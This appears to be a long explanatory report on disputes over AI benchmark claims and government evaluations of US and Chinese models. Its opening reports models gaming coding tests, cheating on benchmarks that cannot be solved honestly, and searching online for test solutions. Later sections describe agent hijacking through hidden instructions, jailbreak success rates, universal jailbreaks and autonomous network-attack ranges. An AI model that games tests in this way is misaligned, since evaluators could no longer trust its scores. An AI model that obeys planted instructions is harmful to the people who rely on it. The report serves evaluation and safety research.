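Averages over several models can hide a larger effect on one of them. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI caught o4-mini gaming the tests on five of 498 tasks and the other four models on none. The gaming added one percentage point to o4-mini's score, which could matter in a close ranking. Attempts to game the tests failed much more often than they succeeded. All 14 models tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess a secret string, and none guessed correctly.

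CAISI could find only the kinds of cheating its reviewers knew to look for. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic avoided this problem by making versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, so any pass proved cheating. Some leading models cheated on most of these tasks, and CAISI notes that more capable models generally did so more often.

In response, CAISI took its coding tests offline and limited its hacking tests to approved websites. It also rewrote its rules because it had never told models not to look up Cybench walkthroughs. During the search, CAISI also discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The difference was accidental, and CAISI learned of it only from transcripts the others had posted.

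### The Llama 4 entry on LMArena

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The rating put Maverick in second place, but Meta had earned it with an experimental version that was tuned for conversation and that the public could not download. Meta had disclosed this only in brief notes.

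LMArena responded that Meta's reading of its policy was not what it expected from developers, and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, in which the experimental version often gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. It also changed its rules and added the released version, which ranked about 32nd. Meta said it regularly experiments with custom versions, and one of its executives denied a separate rumor that the company had trained on test questions.

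The votes were genuine, so nobody had to retract the rating. Meta was at fault for advertising one model with another model's rating. Similarly, Workado had sold a detector for everyday writing by citing its accuracy on academic abstracts.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A score can change greatly even if the model stays the same. ARC-AGI-3, a test by ARC Prize, consists of simple games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize tests models in two setups. The standard setup gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses memory features that each developer built for its own models. For OpenAI's models, these features preserve hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

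In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, a score listed in ARC Prize's *Results*. It did so on the adapted setup, and scored 70.3% on the standard one. Two earlier OpenAI models show gaps of the same kind:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
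| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail on the middle row. On the standard setup, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The best-scoring run cost about $19,000 on the adapted setup, compared with $26,000 on the standard one, probably because the model could reuse its earlier reasoning.

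Both setups have a reasonable defense. ARC Prize wants to compare developers on equal terms, and believes that a truly general AI should manage with its own notes. OpenAI argues that its settings are closer to real use. People playing the games can also remember their thinking from the previous move. When OpenAI first published its 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as the developer reports them along with the cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out only setups that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

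The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. On the official test, GPT-5.6 Sol was far behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, but on OpenAI's setup it was ahead. The choice can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI's launch announcement listed Astra's 99.9% in the same row as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and explained only in a footnote that Astra had run on OpenAI's own setup. Most of the advertised improvement still came from the model, since the score rose by 55 points between the two models on the official test and by about 62 on OpenAI's setup. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (a harness is the software around a model), was therefore only partly right.

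### When a lower score refutes a claim

A second test refutes a developer's score if it uses the model version, tools, amount of computing, tasks and scoring that the developer specified, and the result still differs by more than chance would explain. None of the disputes above quite meets that standard, mostly because the developers had specified so little. OpenAI did not say in December 2024 exactly how much computing o3 had used, or whether customers would get the same model. Epoch's result refuted the natural assumption that the o3 on sale could solve a quarter of the problems under ordinary conditions, but it could not refute what OpenAI had said about its internal model.

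If nobody outside the developer can obtain the model or repeat the test conditions, no result can refute the developer's claim, so the claim has not passed a severe test in Mayo's sense. That should count against the developer. Once the developer names the conditions, two different scores can both be correct, as with GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% and 70.3%. A claim that the model "solves ARC-AGI-3" is then too vague to test unless it specifies the setup.

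Rerunning the test does not reveal contamination, because a contaminated model will get the same high score on the same public questions. The score is accurate, but it does not support the broader claim that the model can solve new problems of that kind, which only fresh questions can test.

Some rapid gains have held up on fresh questions. On recent software weaknesses, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%. Gains also held up in First Proof (2026), a project that gave five AI systems ten problems from research mathematics in October 2026. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and the rules penalized wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that runs Astra with additional software and far more computing, solved nine for $1,888. Each score was two higher than in the previous round.

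A fifth system used Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, and every solution it submitted had major errors. In May, Epoch had estimated that downloadable models were only about four months behind the leading ones on general benchmarks. But First Proof's reviewers judged the system generally less capable than the best model from ten months earlier, in December 2025.

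## US government tests of Chinese AI models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of the most advanced Chinese models. CAISI uses the results to estimate how far China trails the United States, much as Epoch estimated that downloadable models were about four months behind the leading ones. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, was about eight months behind the US frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI had given the model different tests and did not accuse DeepSeek of misreporting any score.

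### Testing without permission

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, the companies behind the models in CAISI's series, release models with *open weights*. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's answers. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately, and the developer cannot withdraw or change that copy. Once V4 Pro was online, DeepSeek could not have stopped CAISI from testing it, whereas DARPA needs the companies in QBI to give it access.

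CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. CAISI sent no questions to Z.ai's service, so the company could not record the test tasks or treat CAISI differently from other customers.

The drawback is that the tester has to set up the model, and a wrong setting can make a good model score poorly. CAISI used the settings the developers recommended. For mathematics, it also used a response format from Z.ai; GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. CAISI then checked its setup by reproducing the developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a vetted subset of the GPQA science questions.

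That check may miss faults that appear only when a model works through many steps with tools. Japan's AI Safety Institute found such a fault when it tested a later model, GLM-5.3, on the public hacking test ExploitBench. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16, below its predecessor's 2.80. The logs showed that it had never submitted anything to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings that controlled whether the model had access to its earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34, compared with Z.ai's own figure of about 8.70. If the institute had published the first result, it would have mistakenly refuted Z.ai's claim. CAISI had followed the developers' advice on preserving reasoning, so its reports are less likely to contain this error.

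CAISI needed cooperation for the American side of the comparison. It tested versions of several US models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. The public cannot get these versions, so outsiders can download the Chinese models that CAISI tested but cannot fully repeat the comparison.

### DeepSeek in 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking

The series began on September 30, 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported results for three DeepSeek models and four US ones on 19 benchmarks. The best US model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost all of them, but the gap varied greatly. In a table CAISI published that December, V3.1 scored 89.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 90.2%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, V3.1 scored 40.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

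CAISI also tested whether attackers could *hijack* AI agents by hiding instructions in the material the agents were working on, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading US models. When testers used a common *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around safeguards, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the US models did.

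The December report covered Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Both models scored 40.0% on Cybench, but on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% to V3.1's 36.7%. It scored 93.1% on problems based on the 2025 Stanford Math Tournament, narrowly beating GPT-5. On politically sensitive subjects, its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

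### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. The hacking test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find a secret string. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. ARC-AGI-2, from ARC Prize, consists of abstract reasoning puzzles. CAISI used the benchmark's "semi-private" set, which ARC Prize does not publish but which a few outside parties may have seen.

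| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% | 73% |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% | 41% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% | – |
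| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% | 92% |
| Estimated ability | | 800 | 999 | 1260 | 749 |

CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated its score on the full set. GPT-5.4 mini has no result on ARC-AGI-2 because of a technical problem.

CAISI read DeepSeek's technical report as claiming that V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released two months earlier. CAISI's results support this for science and mathematics. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests, and was one point behind on GPQA-Diamond, where CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's score. Chance could explain the five-point gap on SWE-bench Verified. But V4 Pro was 14 points behind on hacking, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI therefore refuted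 the general claim of parity, though the claim holds on some kinds of task.

CAISI also found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, counting only tasks that both models solved. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only US model similar enough in ability and price per token (a token is a word or part of a word). In 2025, CAISI had found that a comparable US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model.

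### How an ability estimate becomes a lag

To turn such a table into a single number, CAISI uses a method based on *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory estimates two things together: how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

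pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

Suppose a test has 50 easy tasks with a difficulty of 600 and 50 hard ones with a difficulty of 1,000. A model with an ability of 800 is 200 points above the easy tasks, so its odds of solving each one are 10^(200/400), or about 3.2 to 1, a 76% chance. It has a 24% chance on each hard task. It should therefore solve about 38 easy tasks and 12 hard ones, or 50 in all. Evaluators estimate a model's ability by finding the value at which the expected number of solved tasks equals the actual number. A model that solved 65 of the 100 tasks would have an estimated ability of about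 945.

To express the difference in months, CAISI compares Chinese models with older US models and with a trend line fitted to the best US models over time. Suppose that line passes an ability score of 800 in August and climbs 50 points a month. A Chinese model released the following April with a score of 800 would be eight months behind the US frontier. If it had solved 15 more tasks out of 100 and so scored 945, its lag would be about five months, because the line takes nearly three months to climb the extra 145 points.

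CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro was 800, with a 95% margin of 28 points either way. It judged this similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. GPT-5.5, one of the leading US models when CAISI ran its tests, had 1,260. If the frontier rose by that 460-point difference in eight months, it rose about 57 points a month, so the 28-point margin equals about half a month of progress.

That margin does not cover the choice of tasks. In this version of the theory, once the difficulties are known and every task counts equally, the estimate depends only on how many tasks a model solves, not on which ones. A model that is good at mathematics and poor at hacking can get the same ability estimate as one with the opposite strengths. The estimate is therefore a kind of average, and evaluators have to choose its weights. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain.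 It published these choices along with the formula, in keeping with NIST's recommendation that evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analyzing their results.

### GLM-5.2 and its successor

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI published its assessment a month later. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. It performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as well at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

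Z.ai had called GLM-5.2 the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI concluded in its assessment that it probably was. Z.ai had also claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models used similar numbers of tokens. CAISI rejected this claim, mainly because GLM-5.2 had scored 41.7% on PortBench, significantly below even Opus 4.6. On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. That gap is far too large to be due to chance and is further evidence against Z.ai's claim.

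Z.ai had published no results on safeguards or hijacking, so CAISI had no developer claims to check on those subjects. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it, a much better result than DeepSeek's in 2025. When CAISI's automated system generated new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open models but not as long as the US ones.

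CAISI warns that its safeguard results show only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts. A user with the weights can also edit them to remove the model's refusals. A good refusal score for an open model therefore does not show that nobody can make it help with an attack.

In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, claims that it more than doubles GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. The Japanese institute's results supported this claim, with GLM-5.2 scoring 3.37 points and GLM-5.3 scoring 8.34 under the corrected settings. 日本時事新聞 reports that CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 was about 9.8, but CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, whereas the Japanese testers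 allowed one.

A score of 8.34 out of 16 is 52%. Three months earlier, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of the leading US models of April 2026, scored 57% on the same benchmark in CAISI's test. The test setups differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a gap closer to four months than to eight on this kind of task. The Japanese institute cautioned that the flaws were already public, so the models' training data may have included solutions. It also cautioned that it tested the attacks on one component of a browser, without the browser's other protections.

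### Kimi K3, tested with the British

CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The institutes published a preliminary assessment on July 23 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how K3 was hosted.

On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own report that month gave GLM-5.2 21.4%, and neither document explains the difference. The most serious outcome on the benchmark is *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 did not achieve it in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average. By the rule of three, 41 failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 7% on tasks like these.

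The institutes also had K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable US models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best models succeeded in six or seven out of ten. K3's one success shows that it can take over a small, weakly defended network on its own if someone gives it initial access. Ten attempts are too few to estimate how often it would succeed, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

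K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes noted that the simulated network has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability also has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models, because it came from ExploitBench alone.

### Hidden tasks and large gaps

Outsiders cannot reproduce all of CAISI's comparisons. CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks private to prevent contamination, and its tests of hijacking and safeguards are private too. In May, CAISI said it would later publish a detailed description of PortBench, but DeepSeek would still need the tasks themselves to check its 44% score.

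The complaint applies less to the other tests. ARC Prize controls the semi-private puzzles and could run V4 Pro on them itself. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, and V4 Pro was 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on it too. When outsiders have repeated CAISI's work on a public benchmark, their results for the Chinese models have been close to CAISI's. On ExploitBench, the Japanese institute measured 3.37 points (21.0%) for GLM-5.2, and CAISI reported 21.4%. The results for Opus 4.8 were further apart, at 32.6% in Japan and 38.1% at CAISI, perhaps because CAISI had a version with fewer safeguards.

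V4 Pro falls furthest behind Opus 4.6 on the two held-out benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. In a rough calculation using CAISI's weights, V4 Pro averages 63.1% over the five domains and Opus 4.6 averages 70.7%. The two benchmarks account for about two-thirds of that gap. Without them, and with the remaining four domains weighted equally, the gap shrinks from nearly eight points to four. CAISI's actual estimate comes from the fitted model, not simple averages, but removing the two benchmarks would probably narrow the gap there too.

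Contamination could explain the drop, since it would have raised V4 Pro's scores only on the public tests. But PortBench also tests a different skill from SWE-bench Verified, rewriting a whole program rather than fixing one bug. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, scored 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, almost the same pattern as V4 Pro. The drop may just mean that PortBench is harder for weaker models. To show contamination, CAISI would need an uncontaminated model for comparison, as Xiao and Cheng had.

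### How the choice of tasks moves the lag

CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not pick them by their results. It contrasts this with DeepSeek's report, which presented benchmarks the company chose itself. Committing beforehand is the right safeguard against picking favorable tests, but CAISI's report contains no dated plan that a reader could check. Committing beforehand also doesn't make the set neutral, because giving hacking a fifth of the weight still treats it as a fifth of general capability.

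CAISI also changed its set of benchmarks between reports. For GLM-5.2, it added ExploitBench and dropped ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning, the area where V4 Pro was furthest behind. CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months for V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2, but dropping ARC-AGI-2 could have produced part of that improvement.

British results show that the lag varies even within one field. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports how the same two models did on the institute's own tests. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched US models released four months before it, as CAISI also found, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On the longer simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not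 at the frontier even when released. The institute trusts the short tasks more because it has far more of them. It also found that the gap had narrowed, from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months.

The gap looks even smaller on other sets of tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives August 2026 scores from an index by the company Artificial Analysis: 60 each for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 63 for Claude Opus 5. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading US models in their own tests.

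CAISI gives every model the same token budget on a given benchmark, which is a fair way to compare what models can do with equal effort, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. UK AISI estimated that one attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with the American model. UK AISI also said it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had made no special effort to get their best performance.

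### "American AI dominates"

When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The same announcement described CAISI as a key part of NIST's efforts to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI's own report was far more careful, and its testers expressly declined to draw Lutnick's conclusion. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quoted the report's warnings that the results were preliminary, that the methods had known limitations, and that including models in the evaluation did not "assert their superiority over any other model".

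In the AD-X2 affair, a commerce secretary tried to suppress a result he disliked. Lutnick promoted one he liked, which does less damage because a politician's praise does not change a measurement. But a department that wants to show American superiority might influence which models CAISI tests, which benchmarks it uses and which findings it releases. For instance, Chinese models were always likely to do worse on the measure of Communist Party narratives, which has no bearing on their ability.

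CAISI's work since then shows little sign of such influence. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest US rival on most tests, that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking fairly well, and that Kimi K3 could complete an attack that few models had completed. Its reports on those three models contain nothing like Lutnick's language. CAISI also searched its old Cybench transcripts for cheating, and NIST reported that GPT-5 had found solutions online three times, OpenAI's o3 once, and DeepSeek's models never. UK AISI, which answers to a different government, found a similar lag in hacking. The agreement is good evidence, although the two institutes work together and may share some blind spots. But readers can judge only what CAISI has published, and in 2026 the government limited what CAISI may publish.

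None of the three Chinese developers appears to have publicly answered CAISI's findings. The closest thing to a reply came before the GLM-5.2 assessment, when Z.ai's founder told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's top model in 2026 (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*). He was predicting the performance of future models, not disputing CAISI's measurements of existing ones.

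### What would settle the dispute

CAISI could answer part of the criticism without revealing any hidden tasks by publishing a table of which model solved which numbered task. Anyone could then refit the statistical model with other weights, or leave out one benchmark at a time, to see whether V4 Pro's lag stays near eight months or ranges from two to twelve. CAISI could also divide PortBench at random and publish half. If outsiders got the same scores on the public half, and models did equally well on both halves when first tested, there would be little reason to distrust the hidden half.

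The most direct test would be a new benchmark from a group with no stake in the result, run with settings that DeepSeek had approved beforehand. CAISI's estimate implies that V4 Pro would score about as well as GPT-5, while DeepSeek's implies that it would match Opus 4.6. Those models are about 200 points apart on CAISI's scale, so Opus 4.6 should solve about 76% of the tasks that GPT-5 solves half the time. Even 100 such tasks would be enough to show which prediction was closer. CAISI and DeepSeek would first have to agree on the mix of tasks, because a test of mathematics alone would probably favor DeepSeek's claim and a test of hacking alone would favor CAISI's.

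## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability and safeguards

CAISI could download the Chinese models it tested, but the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) usually has to ask developers for access, because the leading US companies keep their weights private and no British law makes them share a model before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill. It has used this voluntary access to check Anthropic's claim that its Mythos models are unusually good at hacking. It has also attacked several developers' safeguards and found a way past them in every system it has tried.

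### Access by agreement

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that UK AISI had received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute might lose access to those two companies' new models. The US government had asked developers not to share them before release, but dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

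UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, explains what a good test requires. Testers need a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers requests that the public version would refuse. They also need to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on particular tasks. The institute also wanted to talk to each developer's own testers, see their results, and get guarantees that developers would not log its questions.

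The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has not always had full access to the models it tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a December 2025 review of two years of testing, acknowledged that the institute often could not fine-tune models. In July 2026 it still lacked full access to the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Developers have been more open about their safeguards. According to UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

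UK AISI's 2024 plan allowed a few days for automated tests, one to two weeks for tests that need manual work, and several weeks for a full attack by experts. In summer 2026, some outside testers told Axios they were getting days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also reports that testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, which rules out large experiments.

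To save time, UK AISI writes its methods and a draft report, including the kind of headline it expects, before the model arrives. It calls this preregistration. The institute says its research directors and outside advisers review the plan but does not mention publishing it, so readers cannot check whether the final report departs from the plan.

UK AISI reports its findings to the developer before the model's release and publishes its own accounts. It withholds the details of dangerous tasks and sometimes the names of models. Its hacking reports name the models tested, but the *Frontier AI Trends Report* names no model or company, so a customer cannot learn from it whose safeguards failed most easily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side." A company that dislikes one report can refuse to supply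 the next model, but nothing published suggests that UK AISI has softened a finding to avoid this.

### Anthropic's claims about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It said that AI models had become strikingly good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and that the new model "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills". Through Project Glasswing, a program worth about $100 million, it gave selected organizations access to the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. In June it released Mythos 5, which it described as far better than its Claude Opus 4.8 at developing exploits but only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

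Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that the April statement covers two skills, finding a weakness in software (*vulnerability discovery*) and turning a known weakness into a working attack (*exploit development*). An attacker needs both, but a model could improve greatly at one and little at the other. The word "leap" is also too vague to refute without specifying how much progress was already normal.

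UK AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges. No model had completed any of its expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at these 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Such challenges test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across several machines. The institute therefore built *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks containing a chain of weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates the 32-step corporate attack on which the institute later tested Kimi K3. The model starts with access to the network and must explore it, moving from machine to machine until it controls the whole network. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens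 for each attempt.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It averaged 22 steps, and Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16. The later results come from UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

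Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, and chance could easily produce the difference between three successes and six. But the first success, in April, had already established the more important point that a model could complete the attack at all.

The two versions of Mythos Preview also explain a public argument. Skeptics noted that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch found that their point had some merit for the early version, which UK AISI covered in its first report. The version that Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners was stronger. If the institute had used its first results to call Anthropic's claim exaggerated, it would have been judging the claim by results from a different model.

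Epoch then estimated the size of the "leap" by combining about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index and drawing a trend line from early 2025. The later Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. This supports Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploit development, although some of the scores in the index came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

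### Finding weaknesses in real software

The evidence on vulnerability discovery is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, one of Anthropic's partners, thought the model was as good as elite human researchers. But the partners also had far more money to spend on searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid to run them.

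The most informative case was curl, a widely used code library whose maintainers had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five problems, of which one was a real but minor vulnerability and four were false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Curl is only one project and had been checked unusually well, so this result does not refute Anthropic's claim, but it suggests that the jump in discoveries was due in large part to the money spent. A fair test would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and budget, and count the real flaws each found.

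UK AISI's ranges cannot settle this question, because its staff planted the weaknesses. They also cannot show what Mythos would do against a well-defended company, because they lack active defenders, penalties for setting off alarms and much of the security software that companies normally run.

These omissions could matter a great deal in a long attack. Suppose defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps. A model that always finished the undefended range would then finish about 19% (0.95^32) of its attacks. But a capable model might learn to be quieter if noise were penalized, so nobody can discount the existing scores by a fixed amount.

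UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own once it had access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. When the early version failed on Cooling Tower, the institute noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May the institute said it was developing new ranges and adding active defenses to make its tests more realistic.

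### A way past every system's safeguards

To test developers' safety claims, UK AISI looks for *universal jailbreaks*, which work across a range of malicious requests. By December 2025 it had found one for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The forbidden answers its experts obtained with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 systems but does not say how many of them had their safeguards tested.

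The institute also compared how long attacks took on two leading systems released six months apart. It tested both with requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert needed about ten minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the first system. Finding a new universal jailbreak for the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

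Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and luck affects how quickly an expert finds a weakness. Suppose the expert is equally likely to succeed in any given minute, however long the search has lasted. Then, for two equally strong systems, the chance that one takes at least r times as long as the other is 2/(1 + r). The times here were ten minutes and seven hours, so r = 42 and the chance is just under 5%. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but it can't be ruled out. The better evidence of improvement is that defeating the second system required a new attack, whereas a publicly known weakness was enough to defeat the first.

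Even a real 40-fold improvement does not make a system safe. If an expert needs seven hours on average, then under the same assumption a 40-hour working week gives a 1 − e^(−40/7), or 99.7%, chance of success. The search also has to succeed only once, since whoever finds a universal jailbreak can reuse or share it. Future searches may take less effort, since in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

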